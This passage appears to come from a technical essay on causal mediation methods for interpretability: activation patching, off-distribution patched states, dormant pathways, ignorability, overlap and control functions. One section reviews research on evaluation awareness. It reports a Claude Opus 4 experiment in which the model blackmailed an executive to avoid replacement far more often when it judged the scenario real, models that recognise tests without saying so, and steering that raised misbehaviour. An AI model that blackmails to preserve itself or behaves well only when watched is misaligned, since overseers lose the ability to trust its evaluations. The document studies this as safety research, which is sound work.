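Setting the mediator removes the need for ignorability, but a different assumption takes its place. The outcome must depend on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. Imai and colleagues call this consistency. In the notation used here,

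Y(z, D(z)) when the mediator arises naturally = Y(z, d) when the experimenter sets it, whenever D(z) = d.

Without consistency, the second experiment in a parallel design still measures the effect of manipulating the mediator, but it provides no information about the natural mechanism. One study used magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the brain while participants decided whether to accept unfair offers of money. Every participant wore the same apparatus, and none knew whether the stimulation was real. This makes it more plausible that their decisions depended on brain activity and not on knowing about the stimulation.

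Wunsch and Strobl (2018), in *Identification of Causal Mechanisms Based on Between-Subject Double Randomization Designs*, examine designs in which one experiment randomises the treatment and another randomises the mediator. In their example, the treatment is the type of caseworker an unemployed person gets, and the mediator is participation in a training programme. The first experiment measures how the type of caseworker changes participation, and the second measures how participation affects later employment. The product of the two effects is the indirect effect if two conditions hold:

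- **Consistency:** A randomly assigned place on the programme must have the same effect as a place assigned by a caseworker. This could fail if people lose motivation when a lottery turns them away.
- **A homogeneous effect:** The programme must have the same average effect on people whose participation depends on the caseworker as on everyone else.

Wunsch and Strobl relax the second condition by letting the effect vary with measured characteristics. The analyst calculates the product separately for people who are alike in those characteristics, then averages the results. This condition is weaker than ignorability because the analyst can leave out a confounder that doesn't change the size of the mediator's effect.

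They tried these methods on 238 people in a laboratory in Nairobi. Each participant held either a safe project that paid 500 Kenyan shillings or a risky one that paid 1,000 or nothing, and decided how much to give to a partner who ended up worse off. One group chose their own projects, while the other received theirs by lottery and then reported which one they would have chosen. The treatment was assignment by lottery rather than free choice, and the mediator was holding the risky project. The lottery raised the average gift by 38 shillings. The stated preferences revealed each lottery participant's D(0), which provided a benchmark for dividing this total into direct and indirect effects.

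| Method | Direct effect (shillings) | Indirect effect (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark using stated preferences | 23.57 | 14.65 |
| Product, assuming a homogeneous effect | −2.15 | 40.37 |
| Product, letting the effect vary with measured characteristics | 22.62 | 15.60 |

The simple product attributes the whole effect to the mediator, while the relaxed version is close to the benchmark. The sample was small, though, and the difference between the simple product and the benchmark has a p-value of 0.16.

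The experiment also shows how consistency can fail in people. Among participants who preferred the risky project and held it, those who had received it by lottery gave 398 shillings on average, while those who had chosen it gave 200. This may be because partners got their projects in the same way, and people may give less to someone who chose to take a risk. The groups had only about 17 and 23 people, and the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

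An experimenter working on a network doesn't need to assume a homogeneous effect, because they can see which prompts are mediator compliers and measure the effect on them directly. Consistency also holds in the narrow sense that overwriting a component with the value it already had leaves the run unchanged.

Setting the feature by hand can still fail if the analyst describes the intervention too coarsely. D = 1 covers every positive value of a latent, but setting the latent far above its usual range may have a different effect from the network's own activation. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so substituting the reconstruction can change the output even if the experimenter leaves every latent alone. Adding the reconstruction error back in avoids this.

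Combinations of values are harder to handle. To compute Y(0, D(1)), the experimenter copies a feature's value from one run into another, which may create a combination the network never produces by itself.

### Patched states outside the natural distribution

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching individual neurons will eventually produce unnatural combinations in most cases. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the disc's centre, one run lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Patching the second neuron's value from the second run into the first gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

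Swaps between runs always stay within the natural set only if the set contains every combination of the values its neurons can take. A convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the neuron axes. The proof shows that for any other convex set, some swaps fall outside it. It doesn't show that a typical swap does, or that leaving the set changes an experiment's conclusion.

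Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They tested it on 100 contexts at four token positions.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces activations with the autoencoder's version of them. They compared 2,000 reconstructed vectors with natural ones.
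- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** uses gradient descent to find a direction, or a group of directions, that produces the predicted output when swapped between runs. They used a variant called Boundless DAS and compared 1,000 vectors.

They measured how far, on average, points would have to move to turn the natural distribution into the patched one. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline for natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because its consequences depend on the claim being made.

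Divergence does not undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the layer computes the same result as it would without the change.

Divergence is pernicious if it undermines the claim, for example by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a toy network that labels an input A if its score is above zero. Natural A inputs score 0.25 or 0.5, and natural B inputs score 0. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs raises its score to 0.5, so the patch appears to work, but the entire score comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Moving the patched activation back into the natural range for A removes the effect.

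A patch can also cause a change that does not show up on the tested prompts. In an extended version of the toy network, the patched input keeps the label A while a separate context value is below 0.75, but switches to a third label, C, above 0.75. Without the patch, the context value has to reach 1 to produce C.

Hidden pathways are a different problem from selection bias. The patched run gives the correct value of Y(0, D(1)), but the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network normally produces the behaviour in the same way, and a selection correction cannot fix that mistake.

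To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty called the Counterfactual Latent loss to DAS training. Suppose a patch is meant to give an activation certain values of the variables under study. The penalty pulls the patched activation towards the average of natural activations that already have those values. On Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. A version for individual causal directions, tested on a synthetic task with ten classes, had these results:

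| Training | Divergence along the feature dimensions | Share of swaps giving the predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual Latent loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Across 30 training runs on synthetic data, divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in how well the learned directions worked on classes outside the training set. This suggests that lower divergence is useful, but the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and hidden pathways may remain.

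### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier shown how patching a single direction can mislead. Their misleading direction combines two others at right angles to each other:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2.

The disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but later layers don't read it. The dormant direction can change the output, but has about the same value on both prompts. If the prompts differ by Δ along the disconnected direction, patching along v adds

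(Δ/2) × (v_disconnected + v_dormant).

The disconnected part has no effect. The patch moves the dormant part to a value it wouldn't normally take on these prompts, and the output changes as though the patch had changed the feature responsible.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. DAS identified a direction that seemed to carry information about the names' positions, but in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little. They also showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit to the model's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact at a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

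Makelov et al. (2023) still accept patching directions in some cases. In the same naming task, they found a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputed how often the misleading cases arise in practice.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the benchmark prompts but can activate when a patch pushes the model into an unusual state. Switching them off shows whether a successful patch depended on them.

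One experiment tested DAS on a gendered-pronoun task, using models with planted pathways that push individual units outside their natural range. In 81–100% of DAS's successes, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. DAS will therefore use a hidden pathway if one is available, but the experiment doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

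In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on individual units outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches on subject–verb agreement relied on such units. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are encouraging, but the test can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its natural range.

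### Checking a patched value

Setting a feature to a value from a real run is usually safer than setting it to zero or a large multiple of its normal value. This avoids values that the feature never takes, but it can still produce unnatural combinations, as the disc example shows.

A researcher can also measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes this check in a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patches that are far from natural activations, then classifies them as harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. This rule could reject a genuine feature, since patching an important feature should have a large effect.

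Distance may also fail to detect hidden pathways. Liu and Chen tested whether distance to the nearest natural activation could separate successful patches that relied on a planted pathway from those that didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, the patches that relied on the planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

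Comparing two positions is more informative than using a fixed cut-off. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. The researchers compared the shifts caused by their interventions with natural variation across 3,000 trials, and intervened at the next token position as a control. Activations shifted by similar amounts at both positions, but the effects on stated confidence differed markedly. This is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the result, but it doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that exists at only one of the positions.

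A dose-response test sets the feature to a series of values and records the output at each one. Nadaf does this by adding increasing amounts of a concept's direction to a reward model's activations. If the output changes only when the feature goes beyond its natural range, the result is weak evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. The shape of the curve doesn't prove whether the mechanism is natural or an artefact, because moving further along a dormant direction can produce a smooth curve, and a genuine feature may work through a threshold and produce a sudden jump.

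Random-direction controls apply a change of the same size in a random direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends patching unrelated states and repeating the experiment on new prompts. These controls can show that the output isn't sensitive to every disturbance. But they are a weak test of a direction found by DAS, because DAS selected that direction for its effect and a random direction will often do very little.

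A fairer control repeats the search with the genuine signal excluded, as Liu and Chen did. If the search still succeeds, a successful search is poor evidence of having found the feature the model normally uses. However, the model might hold a second, genuine copy of the same information, so this control cannot prove that the direction it finds is artificial.

Liu and Chen also propose rerunning the patched model while keeping each unit after the patch within its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappears. On the same scale, this check scored 0.82–1.00 when planted pathways pushed individual units out of range. It scored 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. First moving the activations towards similar natural ones raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in most of these tests, but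 it was still only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

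## Deciding whether naturally occurring features need a selection correction

An analyst who only has records of which inputs activated a feature can't run the explosives request with the danger latent off, so they have to compare different requests. Ordinary regression makes that comparison fair only under a condition called sequential ignorability.

### Sequential ignorability and two regressions

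*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* combines the two parts of ignorability described earlier with overlap for both Z and D. The treatment must be as good as random among inputs with the same X, and the mediator must be as good as random among inputs with the same X and treatment.

If all this holds, ordinary data are enough to calculate the indirect effect. For an on/off mediator, it is the average over x of

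[Pr(D = 1 | Z = 1, x) − Pr(D = 1 | Z = 0, x)] × [E(Y | D = 1, Z = z, x) − E(Y | D = 0, Z = z, x)].

Researchers usually estimate each bracket with a regression. The first-stage regression predicts D from Z and X and gives the share of requests in which mentioning a weapon activates the latent. The second-stage regression predicts Y from D, Z and X and gives the difference in refusal between requests with the latent on and off. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect.

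With a network, counting compliers and defiers can often replace the first-stage regression. Only the second-stage regression depends on the mediator being as good as random.

The rule against controlling for anything the treatment changes excludes many obvious controls inside a network. Suppose that mentioning a weapon activates an early-layer feature for violent language, which then activates the danger latent and separately raises refusal. The feature confounds the latent's effect on refusal, but because the treatment changes it, adding it to X doesn't recover the natural indirect effect without further assumptions.

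### What the regressions estimate without ignorability

*Causal Mediation in Natural Experiments* (Hogan-Hennessy, 2025) analyses cases where the treatment is random but people choose the mediator. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. People still chose how often to see a doctor, and some had undiagnosed illnesses that could affect both this choice and their later health.

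Theorem 1 in the paper proves that in such cases each regression estimate equals the true effect plus selection bias plus group differences. For the indirect effect, assuming there are no defiers, the estimate is the share of compliers multiplied by the sum of three terms, all for inputs with Z = z:

- **True effect:** E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0) given complier]
- **Selection bias:** E[Y(z, 0) given D = 1] − E[Y(z, 0) given D = 0]
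- **Group differences:** E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0) given D = 1] − E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0) given complier]

Hogan-Hennessy expands the group differences into two parts, but the October 2025 version of the paper has a minus sign between them that should be a plus. For instance, if only compliers activate the latent, the group differences must be zero, but the printed expression generally isn't zero.

For example, suppose requests to the chatbot fall into three types, with invented scores. Assume for simplicity that mentioning a weapon affects refusal only through the latent, so the scores are the same in both versions.

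| Type of request | Share | Refusal score, latent off | Effect of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always activates the latent | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Complier | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| Never activates the latent | 60% | 1 | 1 |

Among requests that mention a weapon, those with an active latent score 5.5 on average and the others score 1. The difference of 4.5 is the sum of a true effect of 3, a selection bias of 2.5 and group differences of −1. Multiplying the difference by the share of compliers gives an estimated indirect effect of 0.9, but the true effect is 0.6.

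The selection bias is positive because the model would more firmly refuse the requests that activate the latent even without the latent's contribution. In a real network this could happen if other features also respond to dangerous topics. The group differences are negative because the latent adds less to the refusal of requests that always activate it, perhaps because those other features already produce most of the refusal.

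The ordinary versions of the requests give even less information about compliers. Without a weapon, the latent is active only in requests that always activate it. These data include no compliers with an active latent, so the regression has to use the latent's effect on other requests instead.

Selection also distorts the direct effect, even if the analyst randomly assigns which requests mention a weapon. The regression compares requests with and without a weapon while holding the latent's state fixed. When the latent is off, the requests that mention a weapon are all ones that never activate the latent, and their refusal score is 1. The requests without a weapon also include compliers, which raise the average to 1.25. The weapon therefore seems to lower refusal by 0.25 through routes other than the latent, although its true direct effect is zero.

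### Ignorability and overlap in a deterministic network

An analyst can add more controls to X to remove selection bias, but each one makes overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe this problem for studies of people in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. As a researcher learns more about each person, a missing confounder becomes less likely, but it becomes easier to predict exactly who received the treatment.

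Many modern estimators need strict overlap, which means that everyone's probability of treatment lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. One reason is that calculating the variance of the estimate involves dividing by this probability, so a group with a 1% chance of treatment contributes 100 times the variance of its treated outcomes.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the treatment from the controls with an accuracy above 1 − η. So if a classifier that reads the controls can predict with 98% accuracy whether the latent is active, η is at most 0.02. If the control is the complete prompt, a copy of the network can predict this perfectly, so η is zero.

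They also prove that with many controls, the treated and untreated groups must have almost the same averages. Suppose an analyst controls for 4,096 uncorrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the latent is active on half the inputs. With η = 0.1, their formula implies that the gap between the two groups' averages is at most about 0.04 when averaged over all the numbers. The limit is looser if the numbers are strongly correlated, as activations may be.

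In some studies of people, a short summary of the controls contains everything relevant to who gets the treatment, so overlap is necessary only for the summary. This can't help with a deterministic feature, because the prompt determines whether the feature is active, and a summary that contained everything relevant would determine it too.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, take a different approach. They want to know, for example, whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The text determines whether an email is polite, so controlling for all of it leaves no overlap. They instead keep only the information that helps to predict the outcome:

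1. Train a language model to predict two reply times from the text, one if the email counts as polite and one if it counts as rude.
2. Use this pair of predictions as the control, and estimate how likely an email with a given pair is to be polite.
3. Compare polite and rude emails with similar pairs, using a method called double machine learning, which limits the damage from errors in the first two steps.

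Because the control is only two numbers, the analyst can check whether overlap holds. In the paper's tests, this method was less biased than using the predicted reply times alone, which gave confidence intervals that almost never contained the true value. But it works only if part of the text signals the tone without affecting the reply in any other way, and if readers perceive the tone the writer intended.

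For the chatbot, the two predictions would be the refusal scores with the latent off and on. An analyst who can rerun the model can measure both. Without reruns, the analyst has to guess the score with the latent off for prompts that always turn it on. That guess depends on finding wording that turns on the latent but doesn't otherwise affect the score, which is close to what an instrument requires.

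Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes using double machine learning on a network's activations. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, such as a respectful tone, and finds the few directions in which the activations differ most. Each activation h then splits into a concept coordinate c and a residual r:

h = Uc + r,

where U contains those directions. The method uses r and any other controls to predict both c and the outcome, then regresses the unexplained part of the outcome on the unexplained part of c.

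Sood acknowledges that this assumes a lot. Once the analyst has controlled for r, the remaining variation in c must be as good as random, and there must be enough of it. The outcome must respond roughly linearly to c, and in the same way to natural and artificial changes. The residual may carry part of the concept's effect, which controlling for it would remove. If hidden factors influence both c and r, controlling for r can also create bias. The proposal includes checks that can reject a concept if the pairs don't yield a clean direction, but it has no experiments.

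Sood is concerned with outcomes such as how people respond to a text, where the network only measures the text. If the outcome is the network's own output, the assumption of no hidden confounders is easier to satisfy. The activations at one layer, across all token positions, determine everything the later layers compute, so controlling for all of r leaves no hidden confounder. However, r and c come from the same prompt, and the thousands of numbers in r may predict c almost perfectly. Even if they don't, the method estimates the effect of changing c while the rest of the layer stays fixed, and a patch measures that same effect without these assumptions.

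### A model's belief that it is in a test

This dilemma only partly applies to text that a model samples. Given the prompt and the text so far, the next token is drawn at random, with probabilities that the model computes. The analyst can therefore hold the earlier text fixed and still observe different tokens, unless one of them has a probability close to zero.

This matters for a widely discussed mediator in AI safety, a model's belief that it is being tested. If models behave better when they recognise an evaluation, safety tests will make them look safer than they are. There is no single measure of this belief. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted awareness, where a model mentions a test in its reasoning or output, from prompted awareness, where it can tell tests from real use when asked.

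Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports an observed difference from an experiment with Claude Opus 4. The model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and to consider which before acting. They sampled 500 responses.

| Verdict in the model's reasoning | Share of responses | Blackmail rate |
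|---|---|---|
| Real use | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | not reported |

The gap of 48.6 percentage points could come from the reasoning before the verdict, but not from differences between prompts, because every response started from the same prompt. For example, the model may have written in some responses that the evidence of the affair was suspiciously convenient, and in others it may have written at length about being replaced. Either passage could influence both the verdict and whether the model chose blackmail.

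Anthropic also cautions that the model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The notice may also matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never mentioned a test in agentic misalignment scenarios. Removing instructions to reflect on their situation eliminated awareness even in capable models.

Later studies changed the belief, or something close to it, in three ways. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence announcing a test to the prompt. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* inserted text into the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steered four models by adding a chosen direction to their activations during the run. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes Anthropic steering Claude Sonnet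 4.5 in a similar way.

| Source | Outcome | Observed association | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Value Leakage* | Bias in answers | Somewhat lower when the reasoning mentioned a test | Announcing a test greatly reduced bias |
| *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* | Compliance with requests | 24–46 points higher when the reasoning described a test of ability and not of safety | 10 of 11 inserted texts moved compliance in the predicted direction |
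| Heidari and colleagues | Statements about being in a test, scored 0–3 | Correlation with an internal measure always below 0.19 | Steering raised the average score by 0.2–1.5 |
| Hobbhahn | Misaligned behaviour | None given | Steering against test-related features reduced mentions of a test and increased misaligned behaviour |

In *Value Leakage*, the observed difference is smaller than the effect of the intervention, whereas we would expect it to be larger if selection were inflating the association. The observed difference may be smaller because some models recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make the two groups of responses more alike than their labels suggest. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has behaved as though it recognised a test while its reasoning showed no sign of this.

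The two results also measure different things. Announcing a test changes the treatment and may make a model more careful through routes other than the belief, so that result measures the total effect of the announcement.

The insertions in *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* are closer to setting the mediator, because the experimenters chose what the reasoning said. They support a causal effect in the same direction as the association, but not necessarily of the same size. The study also shows that a single label for awareness can mislead. A model complies more when it thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thinks the user is testing its limits, so the average effect of "awareness" depends on how often each belief occurs.

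Editing a model's stated reasoning doesn't necessarily change its underlying belief. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, an optional feature of Python, more often in settings that looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. In their main model, type hints were still 7.0% more common in tests than in matched cases of ordinary use, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%. An experiment that edits the reasoning therefore measures the effect of the stated belief, and the underlying belief may have a further effect.

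Steering internal activations can change more than the belief. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 features had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing them may have increased misaligned behaviour partly by undoing other effects of that training.

Heidari and colleagues found almost no association between the internal measure and the models' statements about a test, yet steering along the same direction changed those statements. A hidden confounder could produce this pattern by cancelling out the effect in the observed data, but there are simpler explanations. All 1,000 prompts came from one benchmark, so the internal measure may have varied little. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The steering was sometimes very strong, with an added vector as long as a typical activation, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty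 responses. The experiment measured only statements about a test, so it provides no evidence about misbehaviour.

The interventions make it likely that, in at least some models, believing they are being tested reduces misbehaviour. Hobbhahn also summarises the evidence as showing that removing test awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it has the opposite effect. These results don't establish how much of the 48.6-point gap in blackmail is an effect of the verdict and how much is selection.

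An experiment could measure this without a selection correction:

1. Take each of the 500 responses and cut the reasoning just before the verdict.
2. Continue from that point twice, once with "this is an evaluation" inserted and once with "this is real".
3. Sample many endings for each version and compare the blackmail rates.

Both versions share all the earlier reasoning, so it can't confound the comparison. Some combinations of reasoning and verdict will be unnatural, since a model that has just listed five signs of a test is unlikely to conclude that the situation is real. The experimenter can use the model's probabilities to find the responses where either verdict was plausible, and report those separately.

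### When logs are the only evidence

Evaluation awareness is a fairly easy case, because the observed associations with behaviour and the effects of interventions point in the same direction. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), they point in opposite directions. Researchers told language models how long to reason about questions involving uncertainty that is hard to quantify. Instructions to reason at length made capable models perform worse, but in a simple regression, taking more reasoning steps was associated with better performance. Using the assigned length as an instrument for the actual number of steps restored the negative effect. The effect of the assigned length was enough to decide whether to tell a model to reason for longer.

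An analysis rarely needs a selection correction if the logs contain the full inputs. An analyst who still has the same version of the model can replay each input, including any system prompt and earlier turns, with the feature on and off. If the model samples its outputs, the analyst can sample several continuations of the logged text. Replaying lets the analyst set the mediator's value instead of relying on values that occurred naturally, so the analysis doesn't need to assume ignorability or overlap.

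The difficult case is a log that records only coarse labels for each request, such as its topic, its length, whether the feature was active and whether the model refused. Many requests share a label, so overlap may be good, but anything the labels omit can be a confounder. If the original requests are gone, the analyst can collect new requests with the same labels and run the model on them. The answer will apply to the old requests only to the extent that the new ones resemble them.

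If the model is unavailable too, the analyst should run a sensitivity analysis before attempting a correction. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* provides one that tests how well a result would hold up if there were an unmeasured confounder. If even a weak confounder could reverse the result, the analyst needs to either apply a selection correction, which requires an instrument recorded in the log, or make a weaker claim.

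Companies that host models usually don't let outsiders set internal features, and often don't reveal them either. A correction can't help if D is missing from the data, but researchers can still study the inputs. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* compared refusals on prompts labeled evaluation-like with refusals on prompts without that label. Refusal rates differed by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the author couldn't see either model's reasoning. The author describes the result as predictive, not causal, because the prompts also differed in format and tone. Comparing responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue about testing would give the cue's total effect, but wouldn't show how much of it passes through a belief.

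| Evidence | Selection correction? | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns on the same input | No | Run each input with the feature on and off, and check that the patched state is realistic |
| Feature set at random across inputs | No | For an indirect effect, find the compliers and average the feature's effect over them |
| Logs with full inputs | No, if the same model is still available | Replay the logged inputs with the feature on and off |
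| Logs with coarse labels | Yes, if the labels may omit a confounder and reruns are impossible | Recover the inputs or run similar new ones; otherwise do a sensitivity analysis |
| Hosted model whose internals nobody outside can set | Only for a claim about the feature itself, and only if the provider reports when it is active | Randomise a change to the prompt and report its total effect; for a stated belief, edit the reasoning if the provider allows it |

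## The control function for a selected mediator

When the logs contain only coarse labels and nobody can rerun the model, an analyst may have to correct for selection statistically. Hogan-Hennessy proposes a correction for settings where people choose the mediator themselves. In the Oregon lottery, the treatment Z is winning the chance to apply for Medicaid, and the mediator D is seeing a healthcare provider at least once in the following 12 months. The outcome Y is whether the person then reports good health or, in a second analysis, happiness.

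### Why choosing the mediator breaks ignorability

The starting point is the Roy model, which economists use to describe choices based on costs and benefits. A person takes up the mediator if the benefit is at least as large as the cost C:

D(z) = 1 if C ≤ Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0), and D(z) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose two lottery winners look identical in the data, but one has an undiagnosed illness. The numbers are invented. Health is scored from 0 to 10, and costs are in the same units.

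| Person | Health without a visit | Gain from a visit | Cost | Sees a doctor? | Observed health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed illness | 4 | 3 | 2 | yes | 7 |
| No illness | 6 | 1 | 2 | no | 6 |

The observed difference in health is 1, but a visit would raise health by 3 for the person who saw the doctor and by 1 for the person who didn't. The observed difference is too low because, without the visit, the person who saw the doctor would have been 2 points less healthy than the other person.

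Hogan-Hennessy proves that ignorability fails whenever people choose in this way and the analyst hasn't observed everything that makes their benefits differ. Ignorability would make D unrelated to Y(z, 1) and Y(z, 0) among people with the same treatment and controls, and therefore unrelated to the difference between these two outcomes. But in the Roy model, people act on that difference. Random variation in costs alone wouldn't cause a problem, and the correction uses such variation.

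### The three assumptions

Let W be the instrument and X the other controls. Hogan-Hennessy makes three assumptions:

- **Monotonicity:** D(0) ≤ D(1) for everyone, so winning the lottery never stops anyone from seeing a doctor. This rules out defiers.
- **Selection on benefits:** The unobserved part of a person's reluctance to take up the mediator is correlated with the unobserved part of their outcome, both with the mediator and without it.
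- **A take-up cost instrument:** W changes the probability of taking up the mediator but doesn't change the average gain from it.

An analyst can test whether W affects take-up, but has to defend the rest of the third assumption using knowledge of the setting. Hogan-Hennessy prefers an instrument that makes the mediator easier for some people to take up than others for unrelated reasons, such as living nearer to a clinic.

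Hogan-Hennessy calls these assumptions strong and warns that if they fail, the corrected estimates will also be biased and may be no better than the uncorrected ones. The assumptions are about people, and may or may not hold for a network.

### From take-up to control terms

Monotonicity lets the analyst describe take-up with a threshold. Each person has a latent cost V, their unobserved reluctance to take up the mediator, and takes it up if V is below a threshold that depends on Z, W and X. In the Roy model, V is the unobserved part of the cost minus the unobserved part of the benefit.

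It is easier to work with each person's rank R, which runs from 0 for the least reluctant person to 1 for the most reluctant. The threshold then becomes a probability:

D(z) = 1 if R ≤ π(z), where π(z) = Pr(D = 1 | Z = z, W, X).

This probability is called the propensity score. If π is 0.6, the least reluctant 60% take up the mediator. A person who refuses it must have a rank above 0.6, but the analyst doesn't know the exact rank.

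The correction uses this partial information. Suppose a lottery winner who lives far from a clinic and a loser who lives close to one both have a propensity score of 0.6, and neither sees a doctor. Both have ranks above 0.6, so such winners and losers are equally reluctant on average. If reluctance alone links take-up to undiagnosed illness, the two groups should also be equally ill. Any difference in their average outcomes is then the direct effect of winning.

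The instrument also identifies the mediator's effect. Suppose a lower cost raises the propensity score from 0.5 to 0.6 among people with the same treatment. Only the people ranked between 0.5 and 0.6 take up the mediator because of the lower cost. If the group's average outcome rises by 0.2, the mediator's average effect on that tenth of people is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. As the interval shrinks, this ratio approaches the mediator's marginal effect, its average effect on people who are indifferent between taking it up and not.

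To turn this into a regression, Hogan-Hennessy divides each potential outcome into an average for people with the same controls and a personal remainder, U₀ without the mediator and U₁ with it. Two control functions then measure how unusual a person's latent cost is likely to be, given their choice:

- λ₀(p) = E[V − μ | R > p], for people who refuse the mediator
- λ₁(p) = E[V − μ | R ≤ p], for people who take it up

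Here μ is the average of V. People who refuse are more reluctant than average, so λ₀ is positive and λ₁ is negative. The average of λ₀ and λ₁, weighted by group size, must be zero: pλ₁(p) + (1 − p)λ₀(p) = 0.

The second-stage regression is

E[Y | Z, D, W, X] = α + βD + γZ + δZD + g(X) + ρ₀(1 − D)λ₀(π) + ρ₁Dλ₁(π),

where π is the person's propensity score under the treatment they actually received. Without the last two terms, this is an ordinary mediation regression. γ is the direct effect without the mediator, β is the mediator's average effect without the treatment, and δ is how much the treatment changes that effect. The function g adjusts for the other controls.

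The coefficients ρ₀ and ρ₁ measure how strongly outcomes vary with reluctance, V. In Oregon, people with undiagnosed illnesses may be less reluctant to see a doctor and less healthy if they don't see one. Health without a visit would then rise with V, so ρ₀ would be positive. With this term, the regression can account for the good health of people who stay away without treating it as an effect of not visiting.

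### Calculating the direct and indirect effects

The average direct effect follows from the coefficients:

direct effect = E[γ + δD].

The indirect effect needs another adjustment, because it concerns only mediator compliers, whose ranks lie between π(0) and π(1). They may gain more or less from the mediator than the average person. The formula is

indirect effect = E{[π(1) − π(0)] × [β + δZ + (ρ₁ − ρ₀)Γ]},

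where Γ is the compliers' average latent cost, measured from μ:

Γ = [π(1)λ₁(π(1)) − π(0)λ₁(π(0))] / [π(1) − π(0)].

The first bracket in the indirect effect is the share of compliers, and the second is the mediator's average effect on them. Because the second bracket includes Z, the result is an average of the natural and pure indirect effects, weighted by the shares of people who did and didn't receive the treatment. These direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, but they do if half of the sample is treated or if δ is zero.

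The parametric version assumes that V has a normal distribution:

1. Estimate each person's propensity score with a probit regression of D on Z, W and X. A probit is a standard model for yes/no outcomes with normal errors.
2. Calculate λ₀ and λ₁ from the propensity scores.
3. Run the second-stage regression, leaving W out of g.
4. Put the estimated coefficients into the two formulas.
5. Repeat all the steps on resampled data to get standard errors, because the propensity scores are themselves estimates.

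The semi-parametric version doesn't assume a distribution. The analyst fits separate regressions to people who took up the mediator and people who didn't, with a flexible curve in the propensity score in place of each control term. The curve can absorb any constant, so these regressions don't identify β. Hogan-Hennessy therefore calculates the indirect effect by subtracting direct effects from the total effect, so underestimating the direct effects leads to overestimating the indirect effect.

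### Checking the algebra

The October 2025 paper has a sign error in the parametric version. If V is standard normal, φ is its density and q is the value of V at rank p, the definitions give

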